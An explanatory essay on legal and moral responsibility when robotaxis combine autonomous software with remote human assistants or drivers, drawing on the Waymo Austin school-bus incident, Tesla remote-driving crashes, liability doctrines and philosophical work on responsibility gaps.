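# Accountability for harm caused by systems that are partly remote-controlled and partly autonomous

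## Who can be in control, and who can be liable

Software and remote workers share control of robotaxis, delivery robots, drones and some home robots. The software does most of the driving, flying or walking. When it meets something it cannot handle, a remote worker, perhaps in another country, answers a question, draws a path or takes the controls. The machine's behavior therefore depends on the developer, which designed the automated system; the deployer, which runs it as a service and is often the same company; and the remote worker, who may be employed by a contractor. If the machine injures someone, an inquiry has to establish what each of them did, which is a separate question from who is accountable. The same facts can leave a company owing compensation, a worker facing prosecution and nobody deserving much moral blame.

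### Taking part from a distance

The vocabulary comes mostly from road vehicles. The usual reference is SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known to engineers as J3016. It defines the dynamic driving task as steering, braking and accelerating from moment to moment, watching for and responding to objects, and planning manoeuvres such as a lane change. An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that do that whole task, at least under stated conditions, such as on mapped streets in fair weather. Robotaxi companies aim for Level 4 on the standard's scale of zero to five. At that level, when the ADS cannot safely continue, it must also bring the vehicle to a stable, stopped state, called a minimal risk condition, without human help.

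J3016 defines two ways a person can help a vehicle remotely. Remote driving is "real-time performance of part or all of the DDT", the dynamic driving task. In remote assistance, the automated driving system keeps driving, and a person gives the driverless vehicle "information or advice" when the system "encounters a situation it cannot manage".

Real equipment blurs the line between remote driving and remote assistance. In *Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles*, Shi, Wolf and colleagues (2026) propose distinguishing them by which stage of the vehicle's software receives the person's input. The software senses the surroundings, plans a path, and acts by sending commands to the steering, throttle and brakes. Input that goes straight to the acting stage is remote driving, while input that feeds sensing or planning is remote assistance, whatever controls the person uses.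 For example, someone could turn a steering wheel to show that the car should go round an object, and the software could use the movement only as information about the object. The robotaxi industry uses a cruder rule, according to *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* by Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for decades. Under that rule, if the remote operator has no steering wheel, the computer is driving and is therefore responsible for safety.

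Remote assistance can give a person very different amounts of influence over a vehicle. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) lists four kinds: correcting what the software perceives, settling a path together with it, placing waypoints for it to follow, and giving it a trajectory. In *Automated vehicle safety reforms*, Australia's National Transport Commission (NTC) counts checking and confirming a route suggested by the ADS as assistance. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, add remote intervention, where the person overrides the vehicle without driving it, for example by ordering a safe stop.

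Monitoring is harder to classify than the other activities. Shi and colleagues treat it as part of them, since a person has to be watching for something. The British standards body's definition of remote driving (BSI, 2023) includes watching the road "with a view to immediate and safety-critical intervention". By that definition, a person who watches one car with a hand over a stop button is its remote driver, though under J3016 this is arguable.

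In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman sets out six roles, each with its own duty and with both an on-site and a remote version. Koopman thinks the choice between "driver" and "assistant" is the wrong one to argue about.

| Role | What the person does | What the person should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Runs at least one continuous control loop, such as steering | The duties of a conventional driver |
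| Supervise | Watches continuously and steps in unprompted | Noticing danger even when the vehicle sends no request |
| Decide and approve | Answers a specific question, or accepts or rejects a plan, on request | Due care in that one decision |
| Respond | Deals with open-ended trouble, such as a crash or a stuck vehicle | Sensible and timely decisions |
| Stand by | Waits to take up another role | Alertness, within human limits |
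| Maintain | Diagnoses faults and keeps the vehicle fit for use | Correct procedure and accurate diagnosis |

The "respond" role includes decisions made after an incident, which the J3016 categories handle badly because those categories concern driving. After a collision, somebody may have to work out, possibly using damaged sensors, whether a person is under the car before it moves again. That decision can matter more to safety than routine remote driving.

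The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, takes a narrower view. AVSC (2023) describes remote assistance as guidance without direct control, and Koopman quotes its best-practice document as saying that assistance "cannot perform safety critical functions". Koopman replies that software confident enough to act would not have asked for help. If the answer changes what the car does, the person who gave it contributed to the result. Remote assistants are often asked to read a traffic light, which is part of the driving task under J3016. Koopman is plainly right on this point, though the assistant is responsible only for the answer, not for the whole journey.

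### One request for help, step by step

Suppose a robotaxi at night approaches a dark patch across its lane. The patch might be a shadow or a sheet of plywood.

1. The perception software labels the patch an obstacle, with low confidence. Everything afterwards depends on the software registering that doubt. If it confidently takes a person for a shadow, no request goes out and no human has a chance to correct it.
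2. The vehicle slows or stops and sends a request. It may stop somewhere dangerous. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) also questions J3016's wording here: a situation the ADS "cannot manage" may carry unreasonable risk before anyone has replied.
3. The control centre passes the request to someone on standby. Thin staffing means delay, and poor triage can send the request to a person without the right training.
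4. The vehicle compresses its camera images and sends them over a mobile network to the remote assistant's screens. Lag, dropped frames and blind spots come in at this point, and so do any changes that the workstation's software makes to the picture.
5. The assistant decides, often with only a short time to take in the scene. In January 2024 a Waymo robotaxi went through a red light on a remote operator's wrong command. A moped rider who had a green light fell and slid, as Koopman recounts, and there were no reports of injuries.
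6. Software at both ends translates the answer into a form that the ADS can process, for instance by joining clicked points into a path. The path may differ from the one the assistant had in mind.
7. The ADS takes up the answer, and it can still check it, replan or override it. Here "drive on" may make the planner disregard an object that the sensors really did detect. Shi and colleagues warn that this can compromise collision avoidance, and they want the assistant to keep watching whenever an answer takes the car outside its normal operating conditions. An assistant who has already moved on to the next request cannot.
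8. The car drives on and the system stores a record of who answered, what the screen showed and what the answer was. Or it stores only part of that.

Most of these steps involve choices by the developer or deployer about design, staffing and connections. A problem at step 3 or 4 may cause a wrong answer at step 5.

### Why it can be unclear who acted

The simplest source of doubt is a disputed handover, in which control passes between software and a person, a crash follows within seconds, and each side says the other was in control at the critical moment. ISO 7856 (ISO, 2025), an international standard on remote support for low-speed automated vehicles, names the automated, remotely assisted and remotely driven states and the transitions between them. Clear states help only if the remote operator can tell which one is in force.

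When the software acts on a person's advice, responsibility can be hard to assign even if everyone agrees on the sequence of events. In an incident involving a Waymo car and a school bus in Austin, a person gave a wrong answer and the ADS acted on it. In such a case, the company can truthfully say that the software was driving, and a claimant can truthfully say that the software only did what a human had approved.

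When commands are blended, no single person or system determines even an individual movement. Shi and colleagues describe a remote driver who manually follows a path that the vehicle has drawn over the camera image, departing from it when necessary. Meanwhile, adaptive cruise control may be holding the speed, and a controller on the vehicle may block steering inputs that would lead to a collision. If the car drifts into a cyclist, its steering angle at that moment results from the vehicle's suggested path, the driver's corrections and the controller's limits.

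These problems are worse when records are missing. The ISO standard includes requirements for logging remote support, and Koopman wants American states to make companies keep auditable logs of which person took part in each remote interaction. Without such logs, a victim may know that someone in a control room acted but be unable to name the person or show what was on the screen. Which side is disadvantaged by the missing evidence depends on rules of proof, which crashes of Tesla vehicles under remote driving have begun to test.

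### The legal routes to compensation

The basic legal claim is negligence. The victim must prove that, more likely than not, the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of what a reasonable person in that position would have done, and so caused a kind of damage that the law compensates. The defendant could be the remote assistant who misread the screen, the deployer that gave the assistant only two days' training, or the developer that designed a poor interface. In August, AVSC (2026) published guidance on training and assessing remote assistants. A court may treat a departure from industry guidance as evidence of carelessness, but it need not.

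Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer took every care. The victim must prove that the worker committed a tort (a civil wrong, such as negligence), was an employee, and acted within the scope of employment, a limit that Geistfeld (2024) describes as settled American common law. Scope should be easy to prove, since answering the car's requests is the worker's job, but employment may well be harder. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, explains that businesses traditionally do not answer for independent contractors except in unusual circumstances, and lists call centres among the outside providers on which businesses increasingly rely. A deployer that buys remote assistance from another firm will argue that this rule protects it.

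In a product liability claim against the producer, the victim must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the producer was careless. Such a claim is often no easier to prove than negligence. Many American courts require a claimant who challenges a design to show a feasible safer alternative, which for an ADS means expert witnesses and access to the developer's data. It is also unsettled whether a human's bad answer can count as a product defect. Koopman would resolve this by treating the ADS as at fault for accepting bad advice.

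Under strict liability, the victim does not have to prove fault, but must prove that an activity or thing covered by the rule caused the harm and that the law makes the defendant responsible for it. Blasting with explosives is the textbook example. The torts casebook chapter *Modern Strict Liability* opens with vicarious liability, a related form of liability "without regard to the fault of the employer". The victim must still prove the employee's fault, however, which can be hard when the workforce is remote.

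Compulsory insurance provides a source of payment when the defendant is a contractor with no assets. Under ordinary third-party cover, the victim must still prove that the insured party is liable. Under a no-fault scheme, the victim need only prove the accident, the injury and the cover, but the amount they can recover is usually limited. A legislature can also make the insurer pay the victim first and then pursue whoever was at fault. Koopman favours a result of that kind, whatever legal route is used to reach it. Koopman argues that the developer and deployer should divide the bill between themselves, and that a victim should not have to fight a product liability case when a remote operator's mistake plausibly caused the crash.

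### Punishment, regulation and blame

None of those routes ordinarily punishes anyone. Criminal liability does, so the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, usually including a guilty state of mind or serious carelessness. A remote worker can commit an offence, and in many countries so can a company, but software cannot. A regulator such as a transport agency can fine a company or suspend its permit for a false report or an unsafe practice, even if no one was harmed, and any victim may get nothing from the penalty. People can also assign moral blame without any formal procedure, sometimes long before a court or agency reaches a decision.

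In one of Koopman's hypothetical cases, a robotaxi in Oklahoma can't tell whether it sees a pedestrian or a shadow, so it sends a request to an untrained, sleep-deprived worker in Central America. The worker tells it to proceed, and the pedestrian dies. Koopman concludes that "literally nobody" would be responsible, because Oklahoma treats the automated driving system as the party that breaks the traffic rules and the worker is out of reach. That may be close to the truth for traffic offences and criminal charges, but it goes too far for civil liability. The family could still sue the deployer for careless hiring and training, or the developer over a defective product, though they would lose the simple claim against a careless driver.

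### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried about a more radical case in which nobody is responsible. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that it is fair to hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and have real alternatives. For ordinary machines, the manufacturer is responsible if the machine departs from its specification. The operator is responsible if it works as specified, because the manufacturer has used the operating manual to hand over control along with the knowledge of what to expect.

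Matthias then considers a Mars rover that a technician drives from Earth. The rover falls into a hole during a sandstorm, when signals take twenty minutes to arrive. The technician lacked control, so nobody is to blame and society absorbs the loss. Next he supposes that the rover steers itself, learns from experience which terrain is easy to cross, and again falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can say that the algorithm was sound and that the rover's decision was based on what it had learned on Mars. Matthias argues that as machines learn more for themselves, more of their actions fall outside anyone's control, and that the gap in responsibility widens because society will not give such machines up.

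The argument transfers only partly to vehicles with remote staff. A developer that tests and releases its own software updates has more control than the rover's programmer did. Matthias also dismissed human checking as a remedy because, he argued, nobody would need the machine if an expert could supervise each one. He did not consider remote assistance, a cheaper compromise that restores some human control. One person covers many vehicles and looks at each only on request.

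The most direct challenge comes from Kiener's 2024 article *AI and Responsibility*, which argues that such cases have too many responsible people. Kiener borrows Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver would act appallingly if he shrugged it off as bad luck, and he owes the parents an account of what he did. Kiener concludes that anyone who causes a harm they had an obligation to guard against is answerable for it, whether or not they were at fault. If the vehicle were autonomous, the engineers, testers, interface designers and users would all owe an answer. The number of people involved does not reduce what each of them owes, though the duty may press harder on some than on others.

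Kiener changes what responsibility means more than he refutes Matthias. Kiener's answerability is a duty to explain, separate from blame and from strict liability, so a dozen people can owe an explanation even when nobody is blameworthy. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) had already split the supposed single gap into four gaps, in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Matthias also feared for the foundations of liability in law, but this half of his claim is weaker because strict liability and insurance have never depended on the defendant's control over the particular event.

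### The moral crumple zone

Matthias worried that no one would be blamed, whereas Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, worries that the wrong person is. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's metaphor, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology's reputation.

At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generators, and the operators, misled by a gauge that showed plenty of water, shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers reported human error. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447, the autopilot handed the aircraft to a startled crew, and 228 people died about four minutes later. The two pilots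 at the controls were pushing their sticks in opposite directions, and the design did not let either feel what the other was doing. Headlines again focused on the crew, although Airbus had known of the icing fault and had begun replacing the part. Elish also identifies a structural cause of this blame. Regulators certify an autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can be found to have failed.

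Elish's third case is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software had misidentified her, and Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in automatic braking. Within days the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment, while Uber was not prosecuted. This case is less clear-cut than the other two because there was evidence that the driver had been streaming a television programme, and a driver who looks away from the road gives up control she had. Elish responds that people are known to be bad at sitting idle and then taking over immediately, so the job itself was questionable.

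Remote assistants face the same danger. Koopman strongly recommends against making them personally accountable for their advice, because a company will gladly let an employee take the blame. He still wants them to be legally answerable for negligence or recklessness, with the manufacturer primarily responsible.

Elish limits the crumple-zone idea to perceptions of blame, mostly in America, and makes no claim about who wins in court. The idea also does not hold everywhere. When the Therac-25 radiation machine overdosed patients in the 1980s, the press blamed the computer. That story had broken late, after months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. Experiments raise a stronger objection. Kneer and Christen (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, asked people in the United States, Japan and Germany about an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Participants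 were quite willing to hold the machine itself responsible and partly excused the humans who worked with it, the reverse of what a general crumple-zone effect would predict. But they were judging a written scenario about a weapon, while Elish was describing the first weeks after a real accident, when the public has the operator's name, and in the Uber case a video of her face, but very little information about the software.

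## Waymo, the Austin school bus and a remote adviser's wrong answer

In January 2026 a robotaxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, drove past a stopped school bus in Austin, Texas, after a remote adviser in Michigan wrongly answered a question from the car. It hit nobody, so no court will have to decide who was liable. But the public record is unusually good. It includes the car's question, the adviser's answer and the movements of nearby vehicles, which makes the case useful for testing the different kinds of liability.

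### What happened on East Oltorf Street

The account comes from preliminary findings that the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) released on 3 March in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The NTSB is a federal agency that investigates accidents and makes recommendations but cannot fine or regulate anyone.

At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus heading west stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and two stop arms were out. The street has no central divider, so drivers coming the other way had to stop too. It was daylight and the weather was clear. An empty Waymo Jaguar, heading east, was the first vehicle to stop.

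Three vehicles then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed in the lane to the Waymo's right. Then a remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind the Waymo followed. In total, six vehicles passed the bus illegally, five of them without remote advice.

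Those other vehicles affect how harshly to judge the agent, because someone who watches four of them pass a bus has some reason to think its signals are off. The NTSB has not released what was on the agent's screen, so it is unclear whether the agent could see them.

The NTSB has not determined a probable cause. It has added a similar incident on 25 March to the same inquiry, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months, which means 2027 or later. Two days after the preliminary findings came out, a trade magazine ran them under the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026), so some readers will think the matter is settled. The article was accurate, but its headline put one anonymous worker in Elish's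 moral crumple zone.

### How the advice is supposed to work

Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies about their remote staff, and his office published the replies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). In its letter of 17 February, Waymo said that its agents do not watch over cars but answer requests from the software. According to the letter, each request goes to an available agent whom Waymo has certified for that type of question, such as whether a cabin is clean or which path would take the car round an obstacle. An answer arrives within "a matter of seconds" on average, and the agent then returns to a pool to wait for a request from another car. A separate team in the United States deals with collisions and the police.

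Waymo wrote that its software keeps driving throughout a request for remote help and resolves most requests itself before anyone answers. It sometimes sends a request even when it could confidently proceed. The closest thing to remote driving is a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get clear of a fast road, and Waymo said nobody had used it outside training.

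Waymo's central assurance is that the agent supplies "a piece of data or advice", which the software then uses or rejects. This can easily be mistaken for a promise that a wrong answer can do no harm. In the letter's example, an agent suggested a path, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited until the way was clear. In that case, the car's sensors gave the software independent evidence against the advice.

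On East Oltorf Street, the software sent a remote adviser a request to interpret the scene because it could not reliably determine whether the school bus had its signals on. It could have rejected the adviser's "No" only by relying on its own uncertain assessment. The car drove down its lane without hitting anything, so the lane was evidently clear and a collision check would have found no problem. A system can be very good at refusing dangerous paths and still have little protection against this sort of mistake.

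*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, concludes that the incident casts doubt on the companies' assurances that their software would ignore dangerous advice. That is right about the strong version of the assurance. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had written that its vehicle "would not act upon" guidance that conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk, and an incident like Austin's would contradict that. Waymo had said only that its software *can* reject suggestions. The Austin incident is consistent with that, but it shows that the ability is not a dependable safeguard. How often the software accepts a bad answer is unknown, because all seven companies refused to disclose even how often their agents step in.

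The same staff asked whether the agent had an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture. Neither would explain much, because the agent was in Michigan and a delay of a fraction of a second hardly matters to a car standing still in front of a bus whose arms stay out. The question worth pursuing is their remaining one, why the car followed the advice.

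### A recall that dealt with a different mistake

By January Waymo had already recalled this software because of how it handled school buses. Waymo explained the defect in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle-safety regulator. Waymo's cars are designed not to hold up priority vehicles such as buses. A software release of 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes registered that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the stop arm was still out. Waymo traced the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers found the cause in October and had installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles by 17 November. The company knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

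The Austin school district's own list was longer, with 19 illegal passes. In one of them, according to the district's letter as quoted by Michigan Public (2025), the car went by "while the student was still in the road". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the district also told NHTSA of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software.

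Waymo attributed the defect entirely to software and did not mention remote agents. The recall fix is designed to keep the car still for a bus with its signals on, even if it seems to be in the way. On 12 January the car did stay still, and moved only after a person told it, in effect, that there was no such bus. The fix could therefore have worked exactly as designed and still made no difference that morning.

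On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo reported the fix complete, according to a Reuters story in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The query will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It is not a finding against Waymo, and the public does not know how many incidents "most" refers to, a point that Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) makes in its headline.

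Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citation since March, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). That is some evidence of improvement, but a car is cited only if somebody catches it. Koopman points out that most reports come from Austin because its buses carry enforcement cameras, while reports from Atlanta depend on witnesses. Schools also close for the summer, so the cars meet fewer school buses. A count from Waymo's own logs of every stopped school bus its cars met would be much better evidence.

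If agents' errors caused some of the later incidents, NHTSA will have to decide how a recall applies to them, because Waymo's filing defines the recalled item as a version of the ADS software. NHTSA could say that software which accepts a false answer so readily is defective. Or it could treat the agents' training and screens as part of the equipment, which would extend recall law to remote assistance.

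### A hypothetical: the car hits a child

This hypothetical keeps everything the NTSB reported and adds one invented event. As the Waymo pulls away, a child running from the south side of the street to catch the bus comes out from behind a vehicle in the next lane, and the car hits the child before braking can help. The blocked view matters because if the sensors had a clear view and the car still failed to brake, the main complaint would concern collision avoidance, and the agent's answer would matter much less.

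A January collision in Santa Monica, California, resembled part of the Austin hypothetical. A Waymo struck a student, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, the agent became involved only afterwards, contacting 911 and later directing the car to the kerb. In the Austin hypothetical, the agent acts before the collision and helps cause it.

The family could sue the agent for negligence. The agent's answer would determine whether a car moved off beside a possible school bus, so a court would probably accept that the agent owed a duty of care to the children around it. Whether the answer was careless depends on what the agent's screen showed. If it clearly showed a yellow bus with two stop arms out, "No" is hard to defend. But the prompt combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on, and a flashing lamp is dark in some video frames. Waymo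 also measures agents on handling time, not just correctness. The agent's lawyer would quote Waymo's statement that the software decides whether to use advice.

Few remote workers could pay for a badly injured child's care, so the agent's negligence would matter mainly as a way to make the employer liable. Prosecutors would have to prove far more than a wrong click, such as that the agent was drunk or had not looked at the picture at all. The agent would also lose certification until retrained, since Waymo told Markey that it imposes "instant decertification for mistakes". Press coverage, which had already attributed a harmless incident to "human error", would be at least as harsh after an injury.

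If the agent was a Waymo employee and was careless, Waymo is vicariously liable. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme and found that it followed industry best practice, but the audit would be no defence to this claim. It would help Waymo only against the separate allegation that the company itself trained or supervised the agent badly.

Waymo uses vendors to oversee its agents abroad, and if a vendor also employs the agent in Novi, Waymo can invoke the rule on independent contractors. The family would answer that American courts look largely at who had the right to control the work. Waymo certifies agents for each type of request, can withdraw that certification, and decides what questions the prompts contain. Given this control, the agent's employment by a vendor probably would not settle the question, though it would delay the family's case.

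The family would argue that Waymo, as the developer, designed the prompt badly and had nothing in place to check the reply. The software could ask separately whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its lights are on, and offer "can't tell" as an answer if it does not already. When a "No" conflicts with the car's decision to stop, the software could ask a second agent or wait until the bus moves off. Each of these changes would add a few seconds of delay. Waymo also knew that the lights were a difficulty. In December it had met the school district to discuss collecting data on different light patterns, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026).

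The family would still need the logs to show that the safer design would probably have prevented this collision. If the second agent had seen the same poor picture, a second opinion might have been just as wrong. Waymo could also argue that product liability does not apply to a car that it used in its own service and never sold.

The Austin district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were getting on and off buses, and NHTSA wrote to ask whether it had done so. Waymo had refused, and its car was there at 7:55 on a school morning, within those hours. For the family, a claim against Waymo as deployer has a great advantage over the others because causation is simple. Had Waymo agreed to the request, the car would not have been there, so it does not matter whether the agent, the prompt or the software was at fault. Koopman lists milder precautions, such as putting safety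 drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses.

Waymo would argue that withdrawing the cars is not obviously the careful choice. It reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers over 127 million miles, and if riders switch to human-driven cars, some of those will pass school buses too. According to School Bus Fleet, Austin's school district has recorded thousands of stop-arm violations in a school year, the vast majority by human drivers, but this proves little because there are vastly more human drivers than Waymo cars. Koopman roughly calculates that Waymo's rate of school bus violations was perhaps ten times the human rate. A jury would want a proper comparison per mile or per bus encountered, and Waymo is in the best position to provide one. A company that knew of a specific danger to children and carried on might also face punitive damages, which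 American courts can add to compensation in cases of gross disregard for safety.

### Does "the software always drives" leave victims with the harder claim?

Koopman thinks the industry's account of remote assistance will hurt victims, as the journalist Junko Yoshida reports in *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*. If remote assistants have no safety role, a victim will struggle to sue over an assistant's mistake. The victim would have to claim instead that the "computer driver" was defective, which is "much more expensive" and "much harder to win" than an ordinary negligence claim. If the victim's experts examine the software and find no defect, the victim gets nothing, even though a human error contributed to the crash. Koopman also thinks the companies contradict themselves by denying that the assistants affect safety while answering questions about their qualifications with talk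 of clean driving records and close monitoring.

The law gives his worry some support. In *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, Yoshida interviews Susanna Gallun, a lawyer at the University of Texas at Austin, who explains that the traditional rule would treat an employee who operates a vehicle remotely as a human driver and make the employer vicariously liable. Texas, however, treats the ADS as the operator, and she thinks this replaces driver-based liability with claims about products and how the business is run. Alabama, by contrast, makes the person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle its legal operator. Gallun says the companies prefer product liability to negligence.

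The industry makes a serious argument that remote advisers are not driving. Its software steers, brakes and watches the road for the whole trip, as Waymo and Zoox both say of their systems, and a passenger who tells a driver that the way is clear does not become the driver. On this view, the company that built the software should be responsible if the software acts on bad advice. This position has some benefit for the workers, since it holds the company responsible before them.

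But a statute that names the ADS as operator can decide who broke the school bus law without deciding whether the agent owed the child any care. Negligence has never applied only to drivers. American courts disagree about whether a motorist who waves another into the path of an oncoming car owes a duty to the people who get hurt, but those that recognize a duty do not make it depend on who was driving. Gallun herself wants civil, traffic and criminal law kept apart. No court seems to have ruled yet on whether a remote assistant owes such a duty, and a Texas judge might read the statute more broadly.

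If the negligence claim survives, vicarious liability answers much of Koopman's objection in a case like Austin. The family would need a log showing the prompt and the adviser's "No", together with the bus's video of its stop arms, but they would not need to reverse-engineer anything. Waymo says it logs every interaction, and a court could order it to hand over the records. Waymo would have a poor defence in arguing that the software could have rejected the answer, because the family could reply that the software was defective for accepting it.

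A victim cannot recover through vicarious liability when no employee was careless. The recalled defect is one example, since the software drove past buses without asking anyone, though Waymo's own filing would be strong evidence of that defect. Cases are harder when the agent answered sensibly on the basis of a bad picture, or when nobody can tell whether the agent or the picture was at fault. Suppose a jury thinks there is a 45% chance that the agent was careless, a 45% chance that the screen was so poor that any careful person would have got it wrong, and a 10% chance that nobody was at fault. Neither claim meets the "more likely than not" test, so strictly the family loses both, even though there is a 90% chance that Waymo's people or equipment were to blame. Courts have a partial remedy in *res ipsa loquitur*, a rule that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that careful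 defendants rarely have, when the defendant controlled everything involved. A company that supplies the car, software, screen and agent fits that description well, but one that gets its agents from a vendor may not.

Koopman's preferred solution avoids the puzzle by giving the computer driver the same duty of care as a human one. The family would then have to prove only that the car did something no careful driver would do, which in Austin was driving past a school bus with its stop arms out. This would help most with modest injuries, which vicarious liability serves worst, because a lawyer might well pay for software experts to win a catastrophically injured child's case but would not do so for a cyclist with a broken wrist.

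## Tesla crashes under remote driving, and proving who was in control

Tesla has told the Senate that its remote staff can take control of its cars, whereas Waymo's adviser in Novi answered a question and left the driving to the software. Tesla's arrangement ought to make liability simpler, because a person who steers a car into an obstacle is an ordinary careless driver, and employers are liable for their employees' carelessness at work. Tesla has reported at least three crashes in which a remote operator was moving the car. All were minor, but the records are contradictory about who was in control, and a badly injured person would have had to resolve that in court.

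### Three cars that needed help

All three cars were Model Ys in Tesla's robotaxi service. In July 2025, one stopped on the right-hand side of a street in Austin and would not go forward. The safety monitor, who rides in the car to watch the software, asked for support. A remote driver took over, accelerated, turned left, went up a kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. Tesla recorded a minor injury without hospital treatment. No passengers were aboard, so the monitor was probably the person hurt.

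The second crash happened at 3:44 one morning in January 2026, also in Austin. The details are in Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-14043*, a copy of the federal filing on a website that tracks robotaxis. The software was driving straight along a street when the safety monitor asked for help with navigation. Once the car had stopped, a remote driver took over and continued straight into a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph, scraping the car's front-left fender and tyre.

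In May 2026 an empty car stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston. Platform Aeronaut's *Report 13781-15395* gives Tesla's account, in which the car went onto a grassy slope while getting remote support. The operator kept trying to recover it and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Tesla calls the stump "hidden" and mentions no safety monitor in this account.

In each case the car was stationary when the remote driver took over, so nobody had to take control in a hurry. The remote driver then set off and soon hit a stationary object. Electrek suggests that remote driving suffers from delay and a limited view of the surroundings. This is plausible, but Tesla does not explain in any of the narratives why the remote driver failed to avoid the obstacle.

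Electrek also observes that every remote intervention in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision, but crash reports only cover collisions. Nobody can calculate how dangerous remote intervention is without knowing how often Tesla's operators take over without crashing.

There may be more than three such crashes by now. The pseudonymous blogger Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, counted five remote interventions in the crash data available in late November, but an intervention need not mean that the remote operator was driving at impact. Tesla's newer robotaxi, the Cybercab, had also crashed eight times in about two months, according to Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. It is not known whether a remote driver was involved in any of those crashes. The question matters more for this car because it has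 no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals, as NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) notes, so someone inside cannot take over the driving in the ordinary way.

### What companies have to report

The narratives exist because NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires crash reports. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025. It requires the manufacturers and operators it names to report a crash on a public road if the automated driving system (ADS) was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended.

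A company must report a crash within five days if someone died or went to hospital, a vehicle hit a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, an air bag went off, or a vehicle needed towing. It must report lesser crashes by the fifteenth of the following month, including almost any collision between the automated car and an object, even if the damage is trivial. A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

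NHTSA does not check each account before publishing it. According to *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, its public guide to the data, the agency reproduces what companies submit, apart from redactions and a few reference fields it generates. Companies can claim confidentiality for only three items: the software version, whether the car was within the conditions it was designed for, and the narrative. In the narrative, they are supposed to bracket only the confidential words.

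Tesla redacted every crash narrative in full. According to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*, it was the only ADS operator to do so, and it argued that disclosure would cause it financial harm. NHTSA keeps a narrative secret until its chief counsel rules on the confidentiality claim, so a company can hide one for months by claiming it is confidential.

The narratives became public in May 2026, when NHTSA's data included new versions of all 17 reports that Tesla had filed on its robotaxis up to March. *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026* (Alvarez, 2026) sorts the crashes by cause. In eight, another road user hit the Tesla or caused the contact. In seven, the software was driving when the car touched something, and in two, a remote driver was driving.

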